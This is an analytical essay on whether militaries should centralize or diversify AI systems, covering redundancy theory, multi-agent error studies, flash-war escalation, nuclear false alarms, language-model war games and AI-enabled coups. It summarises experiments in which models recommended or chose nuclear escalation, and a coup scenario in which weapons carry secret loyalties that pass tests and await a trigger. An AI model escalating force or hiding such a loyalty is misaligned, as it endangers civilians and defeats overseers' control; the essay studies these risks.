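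Extra units can introduce a hidden common cause of failure. Institutional Investor retells Sagan's example of a designer who adds engines to an aircraft so that it can survive the loss of one, though each new engine could also explode and destroy the aircraft. Suppose each engine has a 1 percent chance of stopping during a flight, one stoppage in 100 is an explosion, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is then about 1 percent with one engine, 0.03 percent with two or three, and 0.04 percent with four. Similarly, each additional guard might be a terrorist infiltrator, and each additional AI system with access to secret data gives an enemy another way to reach that data.

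People may also shirk because they expect someone else to do the work. An officer may look less carefully at a target that three programs have already approved, though a program won't work less carefully when a second program is checking the same image.

Sagan's last objection is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because a backup makes them feel safe. A commander with several targeting systems might approve strikes on thinner evidence, or send troops closer to the targets, and so lose the extra safety.

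### What the objections leave open

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance, and added that a site that hires guards in a hurry may check their backgrounds less thoroughly and train them for less time. The Pentagon took a similar risk when it added AI vendors faster than it expanded its capacity to test their models.

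Bunn replied that these objections don't show that adding guards fails to improve security overall. Whether it does depends on how strong the harmful effects are, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each new guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn also started at 75 percent but assumed that each new guard reduces the others' chances proportionally, by either 15 or 5 percent. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

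| Guards | Sagan: 15 points less each time | Bunn: 15 percent less each time | Bunn: 5 percent less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard makes the site slightly less safe and six guards are useless, whereas six are much better than one under either of Bunn's assumptions. Bunn considers a proportional decline more plausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards. That is only modest evidence, since the sites' managers could be wrong, but a model in which six guards provide no protection is extreme.

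Larger numbers can also make each guard more effective. Guards may be more likely to fight, rather than run away, if they think they can win. A site with enough people can require two of them to be present for any critical task, so that one traitor can't act alone. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards but might make little difference among 20. Bunn recommends mock attacks to find out how performance changes with the number of guards. A military could test its AI systems similarly, by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch with one system and with three.

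*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three objections. Common causes of failure made the system backfire, while shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of the common causes. Overcompensation didn't make the system backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to a common cause. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true but can't establish how strong these effects are in real organizations.

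The kind of redundancy a military chooses also matters. *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) distinguishes identical units, such as parallel communication links, from different systems that do the same job. It also distinguishes cases in which one success is enough from cases in which every unit adds to the result. Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles are different ways to deliver a nuclear strike, and any one of them was meant to be enough against the Soviet Union. In the Second World War, Germany defended its cities with both fighters and anti-aircraft guns, and every bomber that either shot down helped. But German gunners could also hit German fighters, so using both required rules to keep them apart. Bombers, submarines and missiles can be kept much further apart than AI systems that share a battlefield.

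### AI agents with and without a coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how coordination affects AI agents. They compared five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work without communicating, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralized: a coordinating agent divides up the task and reviews the others' work before combining it.
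- Decentralized: agents debate as equals and try to agree.
- Hybrid: agents have a coordinator but can also exchange some messages directly.

The original study used four sets of tasks, covering financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in the video game Minecraft. A 2026 revision added software repair and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and overall computing budget.

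In the best-known result, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, which never communicate. The factor was 7.8 with decentralized agents, which debate with one another, and 4.4 with a central coordinator.

| Arrangement | Error growth | Average success on all tasks | Financial analysis, compared with a single agent | Minecraft planning, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
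| Single | 1.0 | 46.6% | – | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | +57% | −70% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | +81% | −50% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | +73% | −39% |

According to the revised version, independent agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The 17.2 figure for "error growth" estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already failed on 53 percent of the tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows mathematically that a small team couldn't reach that ratio. If each of *n* agents has the same chance of an error and any error spoils the result, the team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent.

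On average, several agents working without coordination did worse than a single agent, and adding a coordinator brought results back to about the single agent's level. The effect depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, agents could research different questions at the same time, so all four kinds of team did much better than a single agent. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, place the stones and build it in three steps. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about largely unnecessary work.

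Military tasks probably vary in the same way. Sorting reports from ten sectors resembles the financial analysis, while planning a river crossing is closer to Minecraft because artillery, engineers and tanks have to act in order.

In the same study, agents working independently left out information they needed at a rate of 24 percent, compared with 8 percent under a coordinator. But more communication channels also brought errors such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over tasks. These occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and direct links between agents.

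Kim, Gu and colleagues varied how the agents coordinated and how capable their model was. In the main experiments, all the agents in a team ran the same model, so the independent teams resembled the drones that carry identical software and can't talk to one another. Teams with a coordinator centralized authority and the checking of work, but their agents also shared one model. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures therefore can't show whether a military should buy one model or several.

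A small side test did mix models in 13 web research teams. Under a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams in which every agent used the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. These scores measure accuracy, not whether the models failed on the same questions, so the mixed teams may still have been less exposed to a shared flaw. But the result suggests that a military that adds a weaker model for variety may lose accuracy, especially if the coordinator relies on that model's work.

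## Speed and escalation

In one of the Patriot incidents of 2003, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar in response. The exchange ended there because both belonged to the same side. If the radar had belonged to a rival, its owner might have fired back, starting a battle over a mistaken identification.

Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, for example from threats to air strikes, or from air strikes to nuclear attacks. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder with 44 rungs, leading from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. The fear about AI is that two rivals could escalate before their leaders had time to think.

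### Fast decisions and fast exchanges

AI can shorten the time one side needs to detect an attack and respond. It can also speed up the whole exchange, so that each side's attack follows sooner after the other's. The first effect can occur without the second. Paul Scharre notes on the 80,000 Hours podcast that air and missile defenses have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. A warship in this mode shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The decision takes seconds, but if the ship doesn't strike back, the exchange is no faster than before.

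Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile will arrive in 25 minutes and officers need 15 minutes to check the warning, which leaves leaders 10 minutes to decide. If software did the checks in 5 minutes, leaders would have 20. Scharre accepts this as a legitimate reason to use AI in nuclear warning, provided the information also becomes more reliable.

Speed doesn't cause escalation by itself, but it shortens the time people have to stop it. Whether a clash grows depends on how the two sides respond. In a hypothetical example, each side answers every attack with one 1.5 times as large, so after ten responses the attacks are 58 times as large as the first. Leaders have ten days to stop this if each response takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute. If both sides instead answer with attacks 0.8 times as large, the attacks shrink to about a tenth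 of their original size after ten responses, at any speed.

### The flash-war argument

A flash war is a war that machines start or widen before people can stop them. Scharre made the argument in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and again in the interview. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines react faster than people, and speed is an advantage in combat.
2. If one side hands decisions to machines, its rival has to do the same or fall behind, even if the machines' decisions are worse.
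3. The two sides' systems then respond to each other, in ways that neither side could test beforehand.
4. No authority stands above both sides to halt the systems.
5. A mistake or a small clash could therefore grow into a war before anyone can intervene.

The first step is clearly true of missile defense, but the second is less certain. Scharre expects it to take several decades for combat to become too fast for people to keep up with, and thinks militaries can choose how to use the technology. They could, for example, let machines shoot down missiles but leave attacks on the enemy's territory to people.

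The third step depends on the weapons. Drones have to fly to their targets and launchers run out of missiles, so two armies can't exchange attacks as fast as their computers can order them. Cyberattacks and jamming have fewer such limits.

Systems can interact badly even when nothing malfunctions. Leveson describes a US Navy test in which a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, working as designed, fired a live missile that was in a better position. If a military can miss such an interaction in its own aircraft, it is even less likely to predict how its software will interact with an enemy's.

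### The crash of May 6, 2010

The stock market has already had something like a flash war. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent.

US regulators traced the collapse to a fund company that wanted to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, 75,000 in all, whose value depended on 500 large American companies. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs at other firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster and prices fell further. Economists still dispute how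 much of the crash that program caused.

The programs belonged to competing firms and had no common controller. They escalated together because they reacted to the same prices and to one another's trades. This supports the third step of the flash-war argument and suggests that a military can't prevent runaway escalation just by using systems from different suppliers.

The contracts stopped falling when the exchange automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, a long time for a trading program. Buyers returned when trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling and briefly traded for a cent. Regulators later introduced automatic halts for single shares. They also changed the market-wide halts that already existed in 2010 so that a smaller fall would trigger them. The new market-wide rules stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

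The exchange could halt everyone because every order for the contracts passed through it. In war, each side can halt only its own forces. Some trading firms switched off their own programs in 2010, which made the crash worse because fewer buyers remained. A one-sided pause might work better if the shooting started by accident, since a rival whose system only shoots back would have nothing to respond to. But if the attack is deliberate, the side that pauses will lose forces, and in the first seconds its software may be unable to distinguish an accident from an attack. Militaries also can't undo missile strikes the way the exchanges canceled thousands of trades after the crash.

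### One large mistake or several small ones

The earlier figures still apply if the ten air-defense batteries face a rival's patrol planes. At least one battery wrongly fires in 40 percent of alerts if their programs are independent, while all ten fire in 5 percent if the programs share a flaw. Fragmentation therefore makes a clash more likely, but centralization makes the first clash larger.

Whether the separate programs or the shared program is more likely to start a war depends on how the rival responds to small and large incidents. If the rival goes to war after 10 percent of small incidents and 90 percent of large ones, the separate programs lead to war in 4 percent of alerts (0.4 × 0.1) and the shared program in 4.5 percent (0.05 × 0.9). The shared program is safer if a large incident is less than eight times as likely as a small one to start a war.

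The rival may also wait to see what happens next. If one commander controls all ten batteries, a single order can make them hold their fire after the first shot, and the rival can see that the shooting has stopped. Without a common commander, each battery has to decide separately to stop, and one that disagrees can restart the fighting. The order helps only if it arrives in time, which is half of Perrow's dilemma about tightly coupled systems.

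*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) reports that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems. In one example, two allied teams receive the same sensor data, but one fires as soon as its software recommends it and the other waits for human review. Kreps worries mainly about missed targets and wasted munitions, but the consequences could be worse in a crisis. If one ally fires at 70 percent confidence and the others wait for 95 percent, the first shot will usually come from the least cautious ally, and the enemy may well retaliate against all of them.

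Kreps recommends common thresholds for acting on a model's confidence. High confidence could authorize immediate action, medium confidence would require human review, and low confidence would require more information. Allies could adopt the same thresholds without sharing software, but they would have to check that 95 percent confidence from one model is as reliable as 95 percent from another.

Because false alarms spread through shared data, a force can limit their spread by sharing less data between units, while keeping the shared authority that lets it restrain everyone. The history of nuclear warning shows why it might want to do this.

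### Three nuclear false alarms

On November 9, 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, and the computers falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US nuclear bombers and missiles, because their screens all received data from NORAD. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate site.

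On June 3, 1980, screens at the bomber headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon about 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the Pentagon's screens showed different numbers at different times, and NORAD's own systems showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a cheap chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, this equipment constantly sent messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The messages lacked an error check that was already common in commercial systems.

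In September 1983, according to Scharre, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles, one after another, to a bunker outside Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Petrov distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and then reported a malfunction, though he privately put the chance of a real attack at about even. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds triggered the alarm.

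Separate sensors helped in all three cases. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were right, and the errors entered later, in computers and communication lines that several headquarters shared. Officers could discover this because they could check the sensors without going through the faulty part. In 1983 a sensor itself was wrong, so the check had to come from a different type of sensor. Ground radars gave only weak evidence at first, because they can't detect missiles that are still below the horizon.

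The disagreement between screens in 1980 was a reason to doubt the numbers. A platform that keeps every screen identical would have removed that reason by showing everyone the same false number. A military that moves its commanders to one shared interface, as the Pentagon plans to do with Maven, would therefore be wise to keep a separate route to the original sensor data.

The checks also took minutes. Officers had those minutes because missiles from the other side of the world take about half an hour to arrive, although submarine-launched ones can arrive much sooner. A system that responded within seconds would have acted before anyone contacted the radar stations.

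Human judgment is the hardest part to assess. Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the warning system, and Scharre thinks an automated system would have done what its programmers told it to. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that language models can take context into account and might also flag a launch of only five missiles as odd. Rodriguez may be right, but the model would need information that the satellites were new and unreliable, and every copy of it would probably share its assumptions.

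People also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Kreps writes that investigators found the ship's Aegis defense system had worked as designed, but that operators under stress had misread ambiguous signals.

Leveson attributes the harmless outcome of past nuclear false alarms mostly to conservative engineering, which kept the systems simple. The missing error check in 1980 and Petrov's doubts about a new satellite system both fit that account badly. Three harmless outcomes also do not show that the danger was small, since a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

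### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how language models respond to an opponent by having them play national leaders in war games, because no one has observed rival AI systems managing a real nuclear crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on escalation by language models. In each game, one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and ran ten games per model for each of three starting situations.

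Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the peaceful starting situation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use nuclear weapons in any situation, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

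These models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games against each other, with 329 turns in total. In each game, two nuclear powers faced one of seven crises, such as a dispute over resources or the fear of a first strike. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

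At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
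| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times through an accident that the simulation introduced. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the model that had made the move was told that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini reached all-out war once, by choosing it deliberately.

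No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding, even when it was losing. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In terms of the invented example, these models did not respond with smaller attacks often enough for a crisis to end by itself.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. The crises with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Still, a military that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

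### What a military learns from comparing models

If a military relies on one model, that model's tendencies affect the advice it gets in every crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models answered more than 9,500 versions of these five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use.

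The models' answers also varied between attempts. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Commanders who share a model may therefore get conflicting recommendations, even about whether to go nuclear.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a cruder test. A model advises the only nuclear power in a contest with a defenseless opponent, and a launch guarantees victory. In one version, its side is certain to win even without a launch. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

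It would be tempting to pick the most restrained model and use it everywhere, but the results depend heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% | 0% (Sonnet 4.5) | 1.9% (3.1 Pro) |
| Payne: games with tactical nuclear use | 64% | 86% (Sonnet 4) | 79% (3 Flash) |
| Touchent: unnecessary launches, in English | 100% | 40% (Sonnet 4.6), 0% (Opus 4.6) | 53% (3.1 Pro), 79% (3 Flash) |

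The rows measure different things, and the versions of Claude and Gemini vary between them, but all three tests included GPT-5.2. It was the least likely of the three models to use tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's games, but one of the most likely to launch in Touchent's.

How a crisis unfolds may also depend on which model the rival uses. When Payne's models played against themselves, Claude's game ended after seven turns and Gemini's after nine, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling, such as alerts. Each model played only one such game, and Claude's and GPT-5.2's were set in different crises. Even so, a military can't learn how its model will behave in a crisis by studying that model alone, and it may not know which model its rival uses.

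### Objections about realism and prompting

War games played by language models are a poor guide to how people would behave. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a game wouldn't capture how strange people are. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict what a foreign leader will do. The objection is weaker when the aim is to learn how an AI adviser behaves, because then the model itself is what is being studied.

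Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts the second use and rejects the first for now. Matlin also warns that a model acting as referee can introduce escalation by the way it describes events. This may have affected the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 summarized the consequences of each day's actions for all the players.

The fixed formulas that decided outcomes in Payne's game rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules and that each played both leaders. That reasonably defends the comparison between models, but the 95 percent figure is still not a forecast for real crises.

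*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a different game. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models set their own goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a list. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that escalation comes from the goals in the game. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they cite, blame training texts that contain far more about threats and deterrence than about de-escalation.

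League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Both are probably partly right. Payne's models behaved differently from one another under identical rules, which game goals can't explain. But GPT-5.2 also changed its behavior when the crisis had a deadline, even though its training was the same. If goals matter this much, militaries have a serious problem, because a commander will nearly always give an AI system an objective.

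Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the unnecessary launch in 40 percent of attempts in English. The rate rose to 93 percent when it was instructed to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 percent when it was instructed to reason in Japanese. Two allies who use the same model in different languages might therefore get opposite advice.

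None of these games imposed real time pressure or included a human leader who could reject the advice. They test one part of the flash-war argument, whether models tend to answer force with more force, but not whether people would have time to intervene. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, opposes letting AI make any nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. Fewer such promises cover the conventional clashes that might come first.

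The sensitivity to wording also gives militaries a way to reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral 7B. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its answers less random reduced the score by 48 percent. Both changes take a few minutes and require no retraining.

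The study tested one model, with ten games per setting, and the nations still escalated somewhat. If the effect holds for larger models, it favors central control of the settings, because one office could apply a tested instruction to every copy, while separate units might omit it or write their own. But a badly worded instruction would also reach every copy, and Touchent's test suggests that nobody would spot the problem just by reading the instruction.

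## Who can direct, stop and correct the machines

An office that can instruct every copy of a model to consider de-escalation can also instruct every copy to attack. Controlling military AI means being able to direct the systems to a lawful purpose, stop them when they do something else, and correct the flaw that made them do it. Different people may hold these abilities. On a platform like Maven, a commander decides what to strike, the office that runs the software can presumably shut it down, and usually only the vendor can retrain the model.

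### What sharing does for each ability

Directing the machines depends mostly on shared authority and data. Suppose a hospital moves into an empty school, and headquarters wants every unit to stop treating the building as a possible target. If all units use one list of protected sites, one clerk can make the change, whereas ten separate lists require ten clerks to make it, and patients may die if one of them forgets. But a clerk who types the wrong coordinates into the shared list leaves the hospital unprotected from every unit.

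Scharre says that effective control over an autonomous system requires being able to predict its behavior, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does something unintended. Officers can predict behavior more easily when every unit has the same model, because they don't have to learn a new set of failures when they change units.

To stop all the systems at once, someone needs authority over all of them and a link that reaches them. A shared model doesn't help, since identical drones can't receive an order if their radios are jammed. One commander can stop ten incompatible systems, but may have to send ten orders by ten routes.

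Engineers can correct a shared model faster because they have only one to repair. With ten models, they may have to repair one whose vendor has gone out of business.

Separate systems also let a force switch one off while engineers work on it. The US military grounded its V-22 Osprey aircraft for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023. The Navy, which used Ospreys to carry supplies to aircraft carriers, fell back on an older plane, the C-2 Greyhound. If a force had only one targeting model and found a flaw in it, it would have to keep using that model or go without one.

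### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre measures the danger of a failing system by its damage potential, the harm it can do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the time between failure and correction and on the system's inherent hazard, which is how much harm it can do in its task and surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel.

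How quickly a mistake can be corrected depends on the human's role. A semi-autonomous weapon needs approval before each attack, so a person who sees one mistake can refuse the next attack. A supervised weapon continues unless someone intervenes. Nobody can intervene with a fully autonomous weapon until it has finished.

Scharre warns that supervision can be an illusion. An inattentive passenger can do little with a steering wheel at highway speed in dense traffic, though a brake may help someone who is watching a slow car. A supervisor often can't prevent a machine's first mistake but may prevent later ones.

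In a hypothetical fleet, a hundred drones carry four missiles each. A flaw makes them start firing at friendly vehicles, and each launches one missile every five minutes on average. If all the drones are identical and a single order stops them after 12 minutes, they will have fired about 240 missiles.

Now suppose that the fleet has ten types of drone, with ten of each, and that each type needs its own stop order. The first order takes effect after 12 minutes and the others follow two minutes apart. The damage depends on how many types have the flaw:

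| Types with the flaw | Missiles fired by the mixed fleet | Missiles fired by the uniform fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 240 |
| 5 | 160 | 240 |
| 7 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 360 | 240 |

The mixed fleet does less damage unless seven or more of its ten types fail together, which could happen if all ten receive the same false data. It may also fail more often, because any of the types could have a flaw. If each type is as likely to be flawed as the uniform fleet, variety makes the worst case rarer but doesn't reduce the average damage, as with the ten air-defense batteries.

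The uniform fleet also depends more on its communication links. If no stop order gets through, the uniform fleet fires all 400 missiles, while a mixed fleet with one flawed type fires 40.

Designers can build a drone to keep attacking until it receives a stop order, or to attack only while it keeps receiving permission. An enemy that jams the radio can make the first kind unstoppable and disarm the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that the best military reason for autonomy is that a weapon can keep working after it loses contact, but that is also when nobody can recall it. Scharre notes that such a weapon can disrupt its own side's operations even if it never fires, much as a minefield would.

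ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. A person can press a button in that time but can hardly compare an image with a map. Commanders could get waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt, presumably including Patriot batteries like the one that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

ARI's other proposal, which is more useful for correction, would require vendors to document a model's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they could win a contract. Soldiers would then have some idea of where the model might fail, although the documentation would leave out any failures the vendor hadn't found.

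### AI-enabled coups

So far, this has assumed that whoever gives the orders is acting lawfully. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if that is false. Their argument about military AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers to cooperate, and in established democracies soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions.
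2. AI systems that replaced soldiers could remove this obstacle. A head of state might insist that they obey the head of state even against the law, which the researchers call a singular loyalty.
3. Alternatively, someone at an AI company could give the systems a secret loyalty to a person outside the chain of command. They would behave normally in tests and wait for that person's order.
4. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.
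5. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore take over a country.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and weapons that can replace soldiers. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on their pilots, so the danger from military AI lies mainly in the future. Experiments give some support to the possibility of secretly loyal AI, because researchers have already planted behaviors that appear only after a trigger. But producing gibberish after a trigger phrase is much simpler than helping someone capture a capital without being caught beforehand.

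Forethought recommends that no one person control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to put each officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general can use many of them only through human subordinates. Another is to require several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Militaries should also buy from several independent providers, so that no one provider's systems would be enough for a coup, and those providers should not all rely on AI from the same developer. Autonomous weapons should also have a remote off-switch, written in ordinary code, that works whatever the neural network does.

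Buying from several providers doesn't protect against weapons being loyal to one person. If a president makes every company train its weapons to obey the president first, all the weapons will share that loyalty.

The off-switch can also help a coup plotter. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks the military's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A switch that reached every unit would make it easier to disable some of the systems. The risk is therefore greater if the person who can halt the forces also commands some that would keep working.

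### When more providers help

More providers also means more places where someone could plant a secret loyalty. Suppose each company has an independent 2 percent chance of delivering compromised weapons, and four companies each supply a quarter of the force:

| Arrangement | Chance that enough weapons for a coup are compromised |
|---|---|
| One provider | 2% |
| Four providers, and one provider's weapons are enough | 7.8% |
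| Four providers, and a coup needs weapons from two | 0.2% |

Using four providers instead of one nearly quadruples the risk if a plotter needs weapons from only one of them, and cuts it to about a ninth if the plotter needs weapons from more than one. The second estimate is somewhat too high because two secret loyalties help a plotter only if they serve the same person, but it is too low if the companies share a weakness. If a tenth of each company's risk comes from an AI model that all four use to write code, the risk in the second case rises to about 0.4 percent.

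Many past coup plotters had only battalions, which usually have fewer than 1,000 soldiers each, so a quarter of a large army is far more than they had. Protection depends on the other three-quarters being willing and able to resist. Even a company with a small share of the national market could be dangerous if it equips all the units around the capital.

A military may also depend on one system even when it buys from several suppliers. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys AI advice from several providers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters hack it, and it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Similarly, if four companies' drones all accept orders through one platform, a plotter who controls the platform doesn't have to compromise any of the companies.

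### Rulers who kept rival forces

Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Each kept a parallel military that answered to the ruler outside the normal chain of command. This force had to be strong enough, and close enough to the centers of power, to fight disloyal troops there, but it didn't have to be able to win a civil war against the regular army.

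Two of Quinlivan's cases show the risks of having one security provider and of having several. In 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government. Iraq's rulers then created several agencies with overlapping tasks.

In Syria, President Hafez al-Assad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, a parallel force created to protect the government. When the president fell ill in 1983, Rifaat seemed ready to take over, and the Defense Companies were the largest force in Damascus. The president brought in other special units, which confronted Rifaat's forces for about a month in early 1984 before Rifaat gave way. The Defense Companies had become a threat to the government, which survived because it had other rival forces to use against them.

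*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) summarizes research on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years, which found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces outside military command. De Bruin's earlier article, *Preventing Coups d’état*, attributes this mainly to the incentives some soldiers have to resist, and less to the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may fight because they expect the new rulers to disband the guard.

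However, rival forces did not make coup attempts rarer, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin thinks this is because regular officers resent the new force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that De Bruin can't rule out another explanation, which is that rulers create rival forces when they already expect a coup. Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) found that dictators do add such forces after failed coups.

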